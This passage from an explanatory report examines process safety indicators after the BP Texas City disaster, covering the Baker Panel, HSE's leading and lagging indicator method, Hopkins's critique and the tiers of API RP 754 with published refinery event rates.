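Several recommendations dealt with the reporting chain. BP was to examine trends at each refinery and across the group, and report them to its executives and board. The board was also to receive reports of overdue action items. People independent of a refinery would verify that it had completed its repairs, and outside auditors would periodically inspect each site. For at least five years, an independent monitor would report annually to the board on BP's progress, and the board would then report publicly.

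The Panel also wanted a significant part of managers' and workers' pay to depend on process safety performance. This would give people a reason to care about the indicators, but also to manipulate them. The Panel had quoted an American safety standard which warned that organisations may come under pressure to "manage the numbers" when injuries are their only measure. A bonus for reporting fewer releases could have the same effect. The Panel also recommended that BP let workers report most unsafe acts without fear of punishment and independently check that repairs were complete, which offers some protection. But it is much easier to check a repair marked complete than to find a leak that nobody reported, so rewarding low release counts is riskier than rewarding completed repairs.

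### How BP and others responded

BP accepted much of the criticism. It acknowledged that its process safety audits had been inconsistent and had not conveyed how serious the problems at Texas City were. Its group chief executive, John Browne, said of findings that auditors had repeatedly raised, "There was a stubbornness around getting things done." By 2006 the board committee was monitoring six process safety measures for the whole company. The leading measures were overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risk, and action on the recommendations that followed. The lagging measures were uncontrolled releases and two counts of incidents involving the integrity of plant and equipment.

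In May 2006 BP formally contested OSHA citations that accused its Toledo refinery of failing to act promptly on hazard studies, audits and incident investigations. The Panel's consultants found similar problems there. The Panel lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources for safety to cut costs.

The Panel did not think BP was unusual in relying too much on injury rates. It found this reliance unsurprising because OSHA required companies to record injuries but not process safety indicators. OSHA had also used injury rates to decide where to focus its inspections, as Merritt told Congress. Neither the refining industry nor the wider process industries had yet agreed on a set of indicators that included leading ones. Nevertheless, the Panel believed BP already had enough published guidance and expertise to design its own set.

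Two years later, Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the BP baker report*, surveyed people who worked in process safety about the findings. They invited 5,106 subscribers to a mailing list run by a process safety centre at Texas A&M University, and 384 responded. Of the 331 who had read at least some of the Panel's report, 81% agreed with its findings. About 63% thought at least three-quarters of the findings applied to other plants.

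These results give only modest support to the Panel's view that the problems extended beyond BP. Fewer than 8% of those invited took part, and people who cared about the report were probably more likely to answer. Also, 63% of readers said they had been aware of the report's central distinction, between personal and process safety, to a great extent before the accident and the report.

Companies that agreed with the Panel did not necessarily change what they measured. The Panel had published its safety culture survey in an appendix so that other companies could use it, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that few organisations had used it.

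## How a pair of indicators is built for one barrier

The Baker Panel told BP to develop leading and lagging indicators together. *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008) reports that the panel also advised BP to consult guidance such as *Developing process safety indicators*. HSE published that guide in 2006 with the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, after the investigation at Grangemouth. The guide assumes that a company already has a safety management system and explains how to check that its barriers still work.

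### The six steps

The method starts from the accidents that could happen at a site and works back to the things worth measuring. It has six steps:

1. **Organisation.** The company appoints someone to lead the work, and a team if the job is too big for one person. The team should include employees who know from experience how the controls deteriorate. Senior managers take part because they will use the results.
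2. **Scope.** The team decides whether to measure one installation, a site or the whole company. It lists the accidents that could happen there and their immediate causes, such as corrosion or overfilling.
3. **Barriers and outcomes.** The team identifies the barriers against each accident and writes down what each one should achieve. A lagging indicator counts the occasions when the barrier did not achieve it.
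4. **Critical elements.** The team looks for the parts of each barrier that people must get right every time, that deteriorate, or that staff carry out most often. Each of these gets a leading indicator and a tolerance, which is the point at which a poor reading goes to senior management.
5. **Data collection.** Ideally one person gathers the figures, most of which the site already records for other purposes. They go on a single sheet that shows each lagging indicator beside its leading ones.
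6. **Review.** Every few years, managers check whether the indicators still cover the main risks and whether the tolerances are sensible. A new process or the loss of experienced staff may call for different indicators.

The team chooses the lagging indicator before the leading ones, because it cannot tell which activities are critical until it has agreed what the barrier is for. Agreeing on that purpose can be surprisingly hard when the barrier has been in place for many years. HSE suggests asking what would happen without it.

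HSE also wants the list to be short, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long one. Its worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 large tanks. The team there identifies ten barriers. It gives nine of them one lagging indicator and one or two leading indicators each, and covers the tenth through ordinary inspection and maintenance. The site has 24 indicators in total.

A company with several sites has to combine their results, and the last section showed how a total could hide a growing backlog at Texas City. HSE proposes a traffic-light system in which the company's light for a barrier turns red if any site's light for that barrier is red, so a good site can't cancel out a bad one. But with many sites, the company's light may be red so often that executives stop paying attention to it. If 20 sites each have a red light 5% of the time, independently of each other, the company's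 light will be red 64% of the time. HSE also allows sites to give more weight to their most critical barriers, which would reduce the number of red lights but bring back some of the risk of hiding a problem.

### An example: overfilling a storage tank

The site in HSE's example stores liquids such as gasoline, methanol and sulphuric acid. Most arrive by ship, and staff pump them through pipelines into the tanks. One accident on the team's list is a spill that catches fire, and overfilling a tank is one way to cause a spill.

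A tank can overfill because the ship's crew and the shore staff misunderstand each other, someone sends the liquid to the wrong tank, or an instrument fails. Four barriers guard against this: competent staff, operating procedures, communication, and instruments and alarms. The rest of this example covers the instruments and alarms.

The desired outcome is that safety-critical instruments and alarms correctly show when conditions exceed safe limits. For the lagging indicator, the team considers counting the tanks that overflow because a level gauge or alarm failed, but chooses to count all safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during testing. This broader count also includes failures that somebody catches in time.

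The team then asks what keeps the instruments working. Staff have to test them and repair the ones that fail, so the two leading indicators are the percentage of tests and the percentage of repairs completed on schedule.

Each leading indicator needs a tolerance. HSE gives no figure for this one, so suppose that managers accept 5% of tests being late. Suppose also that every tank has a level gauge and a separate high-level alarm, and that the site tests all 320 of these instruments each quarter. The tolerance is then 16 late tests. If 24 tests, or 7.5%, are late at the end of a quarter, the person who collects the figures reports it to the management team. The managers then find out why. A technician may have left, or the tanks may have been too busy to take out of service. The managers might hire a contractor, or stop filling any tank whose alarm test is late until someone has tested the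 alarm.

HSE insists that the management team, not the person responsible for the tests, set the tolerance. A maintenance supervisor who is short of staff has a reason to prefer a generous limit. A company can also set the tolerance at zero, so that every late test is reported to management.

For the lagging indicator, by contrast, HSE wants an investigation every time a barrier fails to deliver its outcome. If six instruments fail their tests, the site should find out what went wrong with each and apply the lessons elsewhere. The count alone doesn't explain the failures, because six corroded sensors and six alarms set to the wrong level would produce the same number.

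The Texas City refinery had left the tower's level transmitter off its list of critical equipment, even though the operators depended on it. A team that started by asking how the tower could overflow would have been more likely to notice that dependence.

### Choosing a lagging indicator that gives early warning

Travers and colleagues at HSE described what the regulator had learned from helping companies use the guide. They advised companies to base a lagging indicator on the smallest deviation they could reasonably detect, such as an overfilled vessel, an overheated furnace or low flow in a pipe. Small deviations happen more often than spills, so companies can collect enough data to see a trend before anything escapes.

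BP had such data in the computer records of the Texas City tower. A count of the startups in which the liquid rose above the transmitter's range would have been a lagging indicator, because each was a failure to control the level. The count would also have given BP up to five years' warning.

Travers and colleagues reported that companies' informal feedback had been very positive, and that much of the benefit came from developing the indicators, because the work exposed weaknesses in the barriers. This evidence is limited because HSE was promoting its own method and, as Travers and colleagues acknowledged, the size of the benefits still had to be confirmed.

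### Four combinations of readings

Once a barrier has both a leading and a lagging indicator, managers can compare them. HSE's guide interprets only the two cases in which they disagree. The table adds the two in which they agree, along with some explanations that the guide leaves out.

| Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The barrier works, or both indicators miss the same weakness |
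| Good | Bad | Staff are doing the wrong work, or doing the right work badly |
| Bad | Good | The neglected work is not critical, or the site has been lucky |
| Bad | Bad | Staff are neglecting the barrier and it is failing |

When the leading indicator is good but the lagging indicator is bad, HSE's explanation is that the barrier is ineffective because people are doing the wrong thing. Suppose technicians test a high-level alarm on schedule every quarter by pressing a button that sounds the horn in the control room. The leading indicator is 100%, but the button bypasses the sensor in the tank. When the sensor sticks, the alarm doesn't sound, and pressing the button more often would not have revealed the fault.

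Managers can also raise the quantity of a safety activity by lowering its quality, as the sociologist Hopkins (2009) points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. For example, they can in good conscience shorten a training course so that more people complete it. He considers it safer to tie rewards to failure rates, especially for equipment, because understating them requires some dishonesty. That is less true of leaks, which workers may not report.

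One remedy is to make the leading indicator measure quality. Travers and colleagues suggest that a site might begin with the percentage of staff who have taken a course. Later it could question staff and record the percentage who understand the task, or watch them and record the percentage who do it safely. This takes more work, but the result is much closer to what the site needs to know.

If the leading indicator shows poor results but the lagging indicator shows good ones, HSE thinks the site is probably measuring the wrong thing. For example, a site might track how many employees have completed induction training, when safety depends more on their competence in a particular process. If so, the site should replace the leading indicator.

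Applying this advice too quickly is risky, because a good lagging reading may be luck. Suppose liquid reaches a high-level alarm ten times a year, and the alarm fails one time in ten. The alarm still has about a one in three chance of working every time this year. A manager who then decided that testing didn't matter would be removing the only warning that the alarm is unreliable.

A poor result on the leading indicator can even cause a good result on the lagging one. In HSE's example, the lagging indicator includes faults that staff find during tests. If 2% of the 320 instruments are faulty, testing all of them will reveal about six faults, but testing only half will reveal about three. The lagging indicator then appears to improve by half, although the instruments are no better and some of the faulty ones are still in service. Sites can avoid this by reporting faults as a percentage of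 the instruments tested. They should also complete the overdue tests before concluding that those tests are unnecessary.

**Good leading and good lagging results** are usually some evidence that the barrier works, but both indicators can miss the same problem. If a critical gauge is missing from the list of safety-critical instruments, nobody schedules a test for it or counts its failure.

When both the leading and lagging indicators are bad, staff are not maintaining the barrier and it is failing, so managers have the least reason to hesitate. But the neglect may not be causing the failure. If the site uses the wrong type of sensor, catching up on overdue tests will only confirm that the sensors don't work.

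### Is a failed test leading or lagging?

The four combinations are only useful if people agree on which indicators are leading and which are lagging. Hopkins argued that HSE's guide was inconsistent about this. He sorted its indicators into three types and found that HSE classified them in three different ways:

| Type of indicator | Example | By HSE's formal definition | By most of HSE's examples | By input and outcome |
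|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Alarm tests completed on time | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Failures found by that activity | Alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use | Alarms that fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The guide's worked example uses test results in both leading and lagging indicators. The percentage of equipment that performs to specification when tested is a leading indicator for the inspection and maintenance barrier, while failures during testing are part of the lagging indicator for instruments and alarms.

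Hopkins is right about this inconsistency, but it is narrower than his table suggests. Although the formal definition he chose does not cover safety activities, the guide elsewhere defines a leading indicator as a check that people are carrying out key activities as intended, which clearly includes testing alarms on time. Nobody disputes that an alarm that fails when needed is lagging, so the disagreement is about how to classify failed tests.

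A failed alarm test can reasonably be counted as either a lagging or a leading indicator. The plant has been running with a defective barrier, perhaps since the last test, so the indicator records a failure that has already happened. But as far as anyone knows, nobody has needed the alarm yet, and the site can repair it before a tank overflows.

Hopkins found similar problems in the Baker Panel's report. The Panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but he thought the trouble with the injury rate was that it measured personal safety. The Panel did not object to lagging indicators of the right kind, since the index it proposed was itself a lagging indicator.

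Hopkins thought it more useful to ask whether events happened often enough to produce a meaningful rate. The answer depends on how many workplaces the count covers. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry, but a single site may go many years without one, so its managers need to count something more frequent. He recommended counting failures in use wherever there were enough of them. Where there were too few, he thought a company should count earlier events and activities, going back only as far as it had to. He argued that if coal mines carried out more safety audits but just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

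This rule applies to performance indicators, but Hopkins still wanted companies to pay attention to events that were too unusual to count. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, the plant had an incident involving abnormally cold temperatures. Hopkins thought the company should have treated it as a warning, even though it would have been useless as an annual statistic.

### How one leak can be both

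In HSE's approach, whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the barrier it belongs to. Suppose a worn gasket on a gasoline pipeline at the storage site leaks a few litres onto the ground. A worker smells the gasoline and shuts off the flow, and nobody gets hurt.

A gasoline leak from a pipe is a lagging event for the inspection and maintenance barrier, because that barrier was meant to keep the gasoline in the pipe and failed. The same leak is a leading event for an explosion, because the gasoline has not ignited and the site still has its controls on sparks and flames and its emergency arrangements.

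The site can learn something different from each view. Because the inspection barrier has failed, somebody should find out why the last inspection missed the gasket. Because an explosion is now closer, somebody should also check whether vehicles or electrical equipment near the pipe could have ignited the vapour. (Whether small leaks become more common before large explosions is a separate question, which needs data.)

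### The replies to Hopkins

The journal *Safety Science* published Hopkins's article in a special issue with responses from researchers and practitioners. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) divides the respondents into two groups. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson supported the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, though they disagreed about what it meant. Others wanted to discuss questions they considered more important. They included Woods, Wreathall, whose contribution was titled "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!", and Zwetsloot, who was interested in whether indicators help organisations learn.

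Several contributors, including Dyreborg and Hale, thought the same indicator could be leading or lagging depending on how people used it. Their view is close to HSE's approach and fits the gasket leak well.

According to Mazri, *Reply to comments* (Hopkins, 2009) sorted the competing views into "relativist" and "absolutist". Relativists define the terms in relation to a particular barrier, as HSE does. Absolutists draw one line for the whole plant, usually at the loss of containment, and look for leading indicators before it and lagging indicators after it. Hopkins found problems with both. Relativists had to accept that an indicator's label could change with the circumstances. Absolutists could not agree on exactly where the line was, and the gasket leak falls right on it.

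Mazri, of the French industrial risk institute INERIS, goes further than Hopkins and argues that the two categories are badly defined, by the standard that members of a category should resemble each other and differ clearly from everything outside it. The terms came from economics, where a leading indicator is supposed to change before the economy does. A turning point in the economy is fairly easy to define, but in safety it might be a release, a weakened barrier or a change in how the company is organised.

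However, Mazri sees an advantage in HSE's method that does not depend on the labels. A site has a realistic chance of finding out whether a missed inspection is connected to a failed alarm, because the path between them is fairly short. The path from a missed inspection to a major explosion is much longer, and many other things can affect the result. But the method looks at each barrier separately and leaves out how barriers affect one another, which is a serious omission because major accidents usually require several barriers to fail together.

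The dispute over labels therefore does little harm for a single barrier. A site that tracks late tests, failed tests and failures in use has the same information whatever it calls them. The labels cause more trouble when companies compare sites. If one site counts failed tests as lagging events and another does not, their totals are not comparable, just as the inspection backlogs at Carson and Toledo are not.

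HSE's own specialists seem to have reached a similar view. Travers and colleagues advised companies not to worry too much about whether an indicator is leading or lagging, because they could waste a lot of time on it. In his slides, *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries*, Travers (2025) says that the distinction "causes confusion" and that getting the right information matters most. He also warns that targets encourage people to appear successful, which may lead them to manipulate the data. A tolerance can have the same effect if managers blame someone for every breach.

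### The OECD's version, and newer editions

The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Industry* (2008) instead divides indicators into "outcome indicators" and "activities indicators". These names describe what an indicator measures, not whether it comes before or after a failure. Testing alarms is an activity, and having alarms that work is an outcome. A failed test would therefore belong with the outcomes, although someone has to carry out the test to discover the fault.

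The OECD's method is otherwise very similar to HSE's. The OECD published an interim version in 2003, tested it with volunteers from companies, public authorities and communities, and then added a seven-step procedure that drew on British experience. Travers was one of the experts who worked on the revision. Like HSE, the OECD tells companies to define the outcome before choosing which activities to measure. It makes acting on the findings a separate step, whereas HSE includes this in the steps for setting each indicator. Its guidance also covers more subjects, including research and development and cooperation with the public. The American standard API RP 754 sorts its indicators into four tiers that run from more lagging to more leading.

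Both guides are old, but neither appears to have a successor. HSE's web page for its guide, updated in August 2025, still lists the 2006 publication. The OECD has continued to add reports to the series that includes its indicator guidance, but there is no sign of a new edition of the guidance.

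## How API RP 754 counts events in four tiers

In March 2007 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association for the US oil and gas industry, and the United Steelworkers, the industry's main union, jointly write an American standard for process safety indicators. The CSB wanted leading and lagging indicators that companies would report publicly across the country, and others for use at individual plants. API issued the resulting standard, *Recommended Practice 754* (RP 754), in April 2010 and published the current, third edition in 2021.

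### Who wrote the standard

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-backed body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published a guide to indicators in 2007. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, its definitions formed the basis of API's standard.

The union took part in 10 of 11 committee meetings and conference calls in 2008 and 2009, and hosted a meeting in Nashville, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). It withdrew in August 2009, and API finished the standard without it. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which records the agency's assessment in 2012 and 2013, describes the withdrawal as a protest against the balance of votes between management and other representatives, including the union's.

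The CSB largely agreed with the union. It found that industry had far too much weight on the committee even before the union left. The committee also had no members from local communities, regulators or environmental groups, and no experts in statistics or epidemiology.

### The four tiers

RP 754 arranges indicators in four tiers, which run from mostly lagging to mostly leading. The examples in the table are invented.

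| Tier | What it covers | Example at a crude oil storage site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A pipe bursts and spills 50 barrels |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A flange leaks two barrels |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tank fills past its safe limit and an automatic valve stops the flow |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | The site completes 92% of its alarm tests on time |

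Only Tiers 1 and 2 count process safety events. Tier 3 includes releases too small for Tier 2, as well as the failed equipment tests that caused much argument over HSE's guide. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) acknowledges no clear line between leading and lagging indicators in Tiers 3 and 4.

At Texas City, the startups in which liquid rose above the level transmitter's range would have belonged in Tier 3, provided the refinery had set a safe limit for the level. The overdue inspections would have belonged in Tier 4.

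A rise in Tier 3 reports is as ambiguous as the rise in near-miss reports at Texas City. CCPS treats it as a possible warning of a larger accident, but as a good sign when a company has just set up a reporting programme. CCPS suggests comparing the tiers, since a site should have far fewer Tier 1 events than near misses. BP's Whiting refinery would have failed such a check, because it reported twice as many major incidents as high potential ones.

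### What puts a release in Tier 1 or Tier 2

API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets out the criteria. A release from a process is a Tier 1 event if it leads to any of the following:

- an injury that keeps an employee or contractor off work after the day it happened, or a death
- the death or hospital admission of anyone else
- an official order for the community to evacuate or shelter indoors, even as a precaution
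- a fire or explosion with direct costs of at least $100,000, which covers repairs and clean-up but not lost production
- the escape of at least a threshold quantity of material within any one hour.

A release that meets none of the Tier 1 criteria is a Tier 2 event if it causes a recordable injury, causes a fire or explosion with direct costs of at least $2,500, or reaches a lower threshold quantity within an hour.

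The thresholds depend on how dangerous the material is and whether it escapes indoors:

| Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, except the heaviest grades | 7 barrels | 0.7 barrels | 0.7 barrels | 0.35 barrels |
| Flammable gas | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| The gases and vapours most toxic to inhale | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |

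A barrel is 42 US gallons, so the outdoor Tier 1 threshold for crude oil is 294 gallons. Steam and hot water have no threshold, so a release of either counts only if it causes one of the listed harms.

Suppose a flange on an outdoor pipe leaks 10 barrels of light crude oil at a steady rate over five hours. Nobody gets hurt and nothing ignites. The total is above the Tier 1 threshold, but the threshold applies to the amount released in any one hour, which is only two barrels, so this is a Tier 2 event. It would still be a Tier 2 event if a dike around the pipe had caught all the oil, because the oil would still have escaped from the pipe meant to hold it.

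Now suppose a pump inside a building leaks one barrel of the same oil in 20 minutes. This is a Tier 1 event, although the spill is a tenth of the size. API sets lower thresholds indoors because the space is confined, people are closer to the release and they may have trouble getting out.

Under the one-hour rule, an event's tier can depend on how long the leak lasted, which staff may not know. CCPS tells sites to assume one hour if they cannot determine the duration. If nobody knew when the flange began to leak, the 10-barrel release would count as a Tier 1 event.

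API applies a different rule to discharges from relief valves, because engineers design the valves to disperse material safely. A discharge above the threshold quantity counts if liquid falls back to the ground, if the material reaches a potentially unsafe place, if people on site have to evacuate or shelter and not just as a precaution, or if protective measures are taken for the public, such as closing a road.

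Under these rules, Texas City's managers would have seen 2004 very differently. The $30 million furnace fire in March and the September release of hot water and steam that killed two workers would both have been Tier 1 events. The contractor's fatal fall in May would not have counted unless a release had caused it, because API excludes ordinary falls.

### Weighing one event against another

Like the injury rate, a plain count of Tier 1 events does not reflect severity. The 2005 explosion and a spill of seven barrels would each count as one event. The current edition therefore requires companies to score the severity of each Tier 1 event.

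The scale has five categories: harm to people, damage from fire or explosion, quantity released, effects on the community, and harm to the environment off site. An event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each, so the maximum is 135. A spill of 10 barrels in an hour, with no dike to catch it and no other harm, scores 1 point. The March 2004 fire would have scored 9 for damage if the whole $30 million was direct cost.

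The scale doesn't distinguish between accidents above a certain severity. Multiple worker deaths score 27 points, whether two people die or fifteen. A company can add up its points and divide by hours worked to get a severity rate, but one terrible accident may dominate the result for years.

### The event rate and its denominator

The event rate uses the same formula as the recordable injury rate:

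event rate = events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A site with 3 Tier 1 events in 6 million hours worked has a rate of 3 × 200,000 ÷ 6,000,000, or 0.10. Companies may also multiply by 1,000,000, which gives 0.50 for the same record, so anyone comparing two rates has to check which multiplier each company used.

The hours used to calculate the rate include those of contractors, which the CSB welcomed. Contractors can make up half of the workforce in these industries, and they often work during startups and shutdowns, when the risk is high. API leaves out hours spent on major construction projects, because a large project could add so many hours that the rate would fall even if safety had not improved.

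Hours worked may seem an odd denominator for releases, because pipes corrode whether or not anyone is nearby. The rate can change even when the number of releases does not. Suppose the site above still has three Tier 1 events. If it automates some of its work and cuts its hours from 6 million to 4 million, its rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If it instead hires painters for an extra 2 million hours, its rate falls to 0.075.

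An industry's event rate can stay almost flat while the number of events falls, if hours worked fall too. Figures from AFPM, a trade association for refiners and petrochemical companies, show that Tier 1 events at US refineries fell 17%, from 102 in 2019 to 85 in 2020. Hours worked also fell 17%, and the rate rose only slightly, from 0.0608 to 0.0612. Events per refinery fell by about 18%.

API defends hours worked as a compromise between data that companies already have, relevance to harm and suitability for different kinds of plant. It considered throughput and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, a hazard score, but decided that neither struck this balance. Hours worked do have some relevance to harm, because a release on a crowded site can injure more people. Throughput would also be awkward for comparing a refinery with a plant that makes small amounts of a very toxic chemical. Hours worked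 are probably good enough for comparing similar sites in ordinary years, as long as the number of events appears beside the rate.

### Why companies can compare only the top two tiers

Companies can compare their Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates because the release thresholds, such as seven barrels of crude oil, are the same everywhere. Some inconsistency is still possible because companies may measure releases by weight or by volume and choose between two ways of classifying materials. API tells them to stick to one choice. It also provides about 100 worked examples for difficult cases, which it calls perhaps the most used part of the standard.

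Tier 3 depends on limits that each site sets for itself. Suppose that two sites have identical tanks, and one sets its safe limit at 85% full while the other chooses 95%. The more cautious site will record more breaches of the limit and look worse. Tier 4 has the same problem, because sites also choose how often to test their equipment. CCPS concludes that both tiers are too specific to a facility for comparisons between companies, and means them mainly for internal use. (An equivalent scale for AI oversight would also need definitions that mean the same thing in every organisation.)

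The CSB considered the lack of standard definitions in Tiers 3 and 4 a serious shortcoming because it limits what other companies and the public can learn. In the CSB's *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute Has Made Acceptable Progress on Recommendation*, chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso called for "more robust leading indicators to compare performance across industry". Standardizing these indicators would be difficult but possible. An industry could agree on how often to test relief valves and how to count late tests, although sites with dirtier or more corrosive materials would have good reasons to test more often.

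### Later editions and related guidance

The second edition, published in 2016, raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire and explosion damage from $25,000 to $100,000, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, and added guidance on Tiers 3 and 4. It also introduced the severity scores, which were optional at first.

The third edition made the scores mandatory and let companies classify materials under an international system for labelling chemicals. It also changed the rules for corrosive materials, because releases of them had tended to do less harm than releases of toxic or flammable ones. An outdoor release of a strong acid can no longer reach Tier 1 on quantity alone, and a moderate acid no longer has a threshold in Tier 1 or Tier 2. CCPS points out that these changes may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of acid that escapes.

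CCPS revises its own guide to match API's. The CCPS guide is voluntary and covers a wider range of industries, including mining, paper and food. It recommends that companies choose indicators in every tier and include a measure of safety culture.

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) adapted the system for drilling and production in its Report 456, first published in 2011. IOGP's *Process safety* (2023) describes the report's third edition, which follows the 2021 version of RP 754. IOGP also collects event data from its members, most recently for 2025. Its *Safety performance indicators* (2026) warns that these figures, which companies submit voluntarily, may not represent the whole industry.

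### What the published rates show

For 2025, API received data from 26 companies with 92 US refineries, which had 94% of the country's refining capacity. The table gives API's figures for the last five years.

| Year | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 96 | 0.0770 | 219 | 0.1756 |
| 2022 | 92 | 0.0682 | 233 | 0.1728 |
| 2023 | 85 | 0.0604 | 211 | 0.1500 |
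| 2024 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

Both rates fell in 2025, but API advises against reading much into a single year because the events are rare. It prefers a five-year rolling average, which was 0.0655 for Tier 1 and 0.1605 for Tier 2. API reports that these averages have fallen by 33% and 34% since 2012 and have recently levelled off. The Tier 1 average was lowest in 2020, at 0.0606.

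How large the long-term improvement looks depends on the starting year. API's figure for 2012 averages only two years, and one of them, 2011, had the highest Tier 1 rate in the series. Measured from 2015, the first year with a full five-year average, the declines are 26% and 28%. AFPM's *Health & Safety* claims that Tier 1 rates have halved over the last decade. In AFPM's table, the refining rate fell by 56% from 2011 to 2022, but by only 31% from 2012 to 2022.

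Changes in the rules may also have contributed. Tier 1 events in API's data fell from 147 in 2015 to 84 in 2016, the year the damage threshold quadrupled. The new threshold is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because fires that no longer caused enough damage for Tier 1 should have moved into Tier 2, and Tier 2 events also fell, from 290 to 260.

### The CSB's objections and the closing of its recommendation

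In its 2012 assessment, the CSB called the four tiers a useful framework and welcomed the firm requirement to report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events publicly. It also listed nine shortcomings. The most serious was that a single site, and perhaps most companies, would have too few of these events for the counts to be meaningful, a problem the CSB said the standard did not address.

The 2025 figures support the objection. The 92 refineries had 77 Tier 1 events, an average of 0.84 each. If every refinery had the same risk, about 40 of them would still have reported none by chance. A five-year average helps with national trends but is much less useful for a single refinery. The expected number of Tier 1 events at an average refinery is about four in five years. If the refinery's risk doubled in the fifth year, the expected number would rise to about five, and nobody could tell that increase from bad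 luck.

The CSB also thought the standard left out many useful warnings, such as releases that stayed below the thresholds because the controls worked. These belong in Tier 3, where the reporting requirements were vague. The CSB complained, too, that the standard did too little to protect employees who report near misses. Fear of blame had already distorted the records at Texas City.

Public reporting gives outsiders little information about individual plants. API's annual summary covers US refining as a whole and names no company or refinery, and only companies that take part in the survey can use its data portal. Someone who lives beside a refinery cannot learn from the summary how many Tier 1 events that refinery had last year. Company-wide rates can also hide a bad site. If the site with a rate of 0.10 belonged to a company whose other refineries worked 24 million hours without a Tier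 1 event, the company's rate would be 0.02, about a third of the national figure.

Despite its criticisms, the CSB kept the recommendation open with an "acceptable" status in 2012 because it expected API to revise the standard soon. It closed API's part on 25 October 2022 as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) found that the drafting committee had met the national rules on openness and balance but lacked the community groups, regulators and scientists the CSB had asked for. The CSB noted that membership was voluntary and that API had invited a broad range of people.

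The same summary describes RP 754 as providing both leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting. That reading is generous, because API intends only Tiers 1 and 2 for nationwide public reporting, and both count releases that have already happened. CCPS partly supports the reading, since it treats Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events. The summary does not mention the problem of small numbers again.

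The CSB closed the union's part as an "Acceptable Action" on 30 March 2023 because the union had been heavily involved in the first edition before withdrawing. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reported in April 2025 that the CSB had closed all its Texas City recommendations except one to OSHA.

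## How well the indicators predict major accidents

The average American refinery has less than one Tier 1 event a year, and an explosion on the scale of Texas City is far rarer. Managers therefore track more frequent problems, such as injuries, small leaks and late inspections. Tracking these is worthwhile because it prompts repairs, but the evidence that they predict major accidents is much weaker than the volume of guidance suggests.

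### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents foreshadow large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich claimed that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety professionals draw this as a triangle with the harmless accidents at the base. Rebbitt (2014) writes in *Pyramid Power* that the triangle has acquired "cult-like status" among them.

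Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, identify two claims in the theory as people now use it, that minor accidents outnumber major ones in the proportions of a triangle and that both have similar causes. Managers need the second claim to be true, because otherwise preventing minor accidents may do nothing to prevent major ones.

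Suppose a plant records 3,000 minor injuries and ten deaths over several decades, a ratio of 300 to one. Cuts and sprains account for 2,000 of the minor injuries and none of the deaths, while releases account for 50 minor injuries and six deaths. If better gloves and lifting equipment had prevented half the cuts and sprains, the plant would have had a third fewer minor injuries but still ten deaths, a ratio of 200 to one.

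Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. According to *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), researchers have no access to his database and don't know whether it covered one workplace or an entire industry.

Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 American mines to test whether lesser incidents at a mine changed the probability of a death there in later years, and whether more serious incidents had a larger effect. Following each mine over time is a better test than comparing industry totals. *The "safety triangle"* (2018), a summary from NIOSH, the federal research institute that did the study, gives a qualified yes, calling the triangle a "useful, yet complicated, theory" for preventing severe injuries.

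Critics of the injury rate can accept that result, because a death in the mining records may have the same cause as minor injuries. Bad traffic rules, for example, could easily cause several bruises and later the death of one worker crushed by a truck. A refinery explosion has less in common with the cuts and falls that make up most of a refinery's injury rate.

### Injury rates and chemical accidents

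*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) is the most direct test for the process industries. American plants that store more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must report serious accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers matched 1,086 of these plants with the injury records that OSHA collected from them between 1996 and 2000.

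The study covered two kinds of chemical accident. About 9% of the plants had had an accident that injured someone. About 5% had reported one that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

Plants with an accident of the second kind had fewer injuries and illnesses than the others, averaging 2.62 a year for every 100 full-time workers compared with 3.46. The mix of industries helps explain this. The plants with the most injuries included many poultry processors, which stored relatively little hazardous material, while petrochemical plants had fewer injuries but much more material that could explode.

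Elliott and colleagues gave each plant a hazard score. A chemical added one point if the plant held twice the reporting threshold, two points if it held four times the threshold, and another point for each further doubling. A plant with one chemical at four times its threshold and another at twice its threshold would score three.

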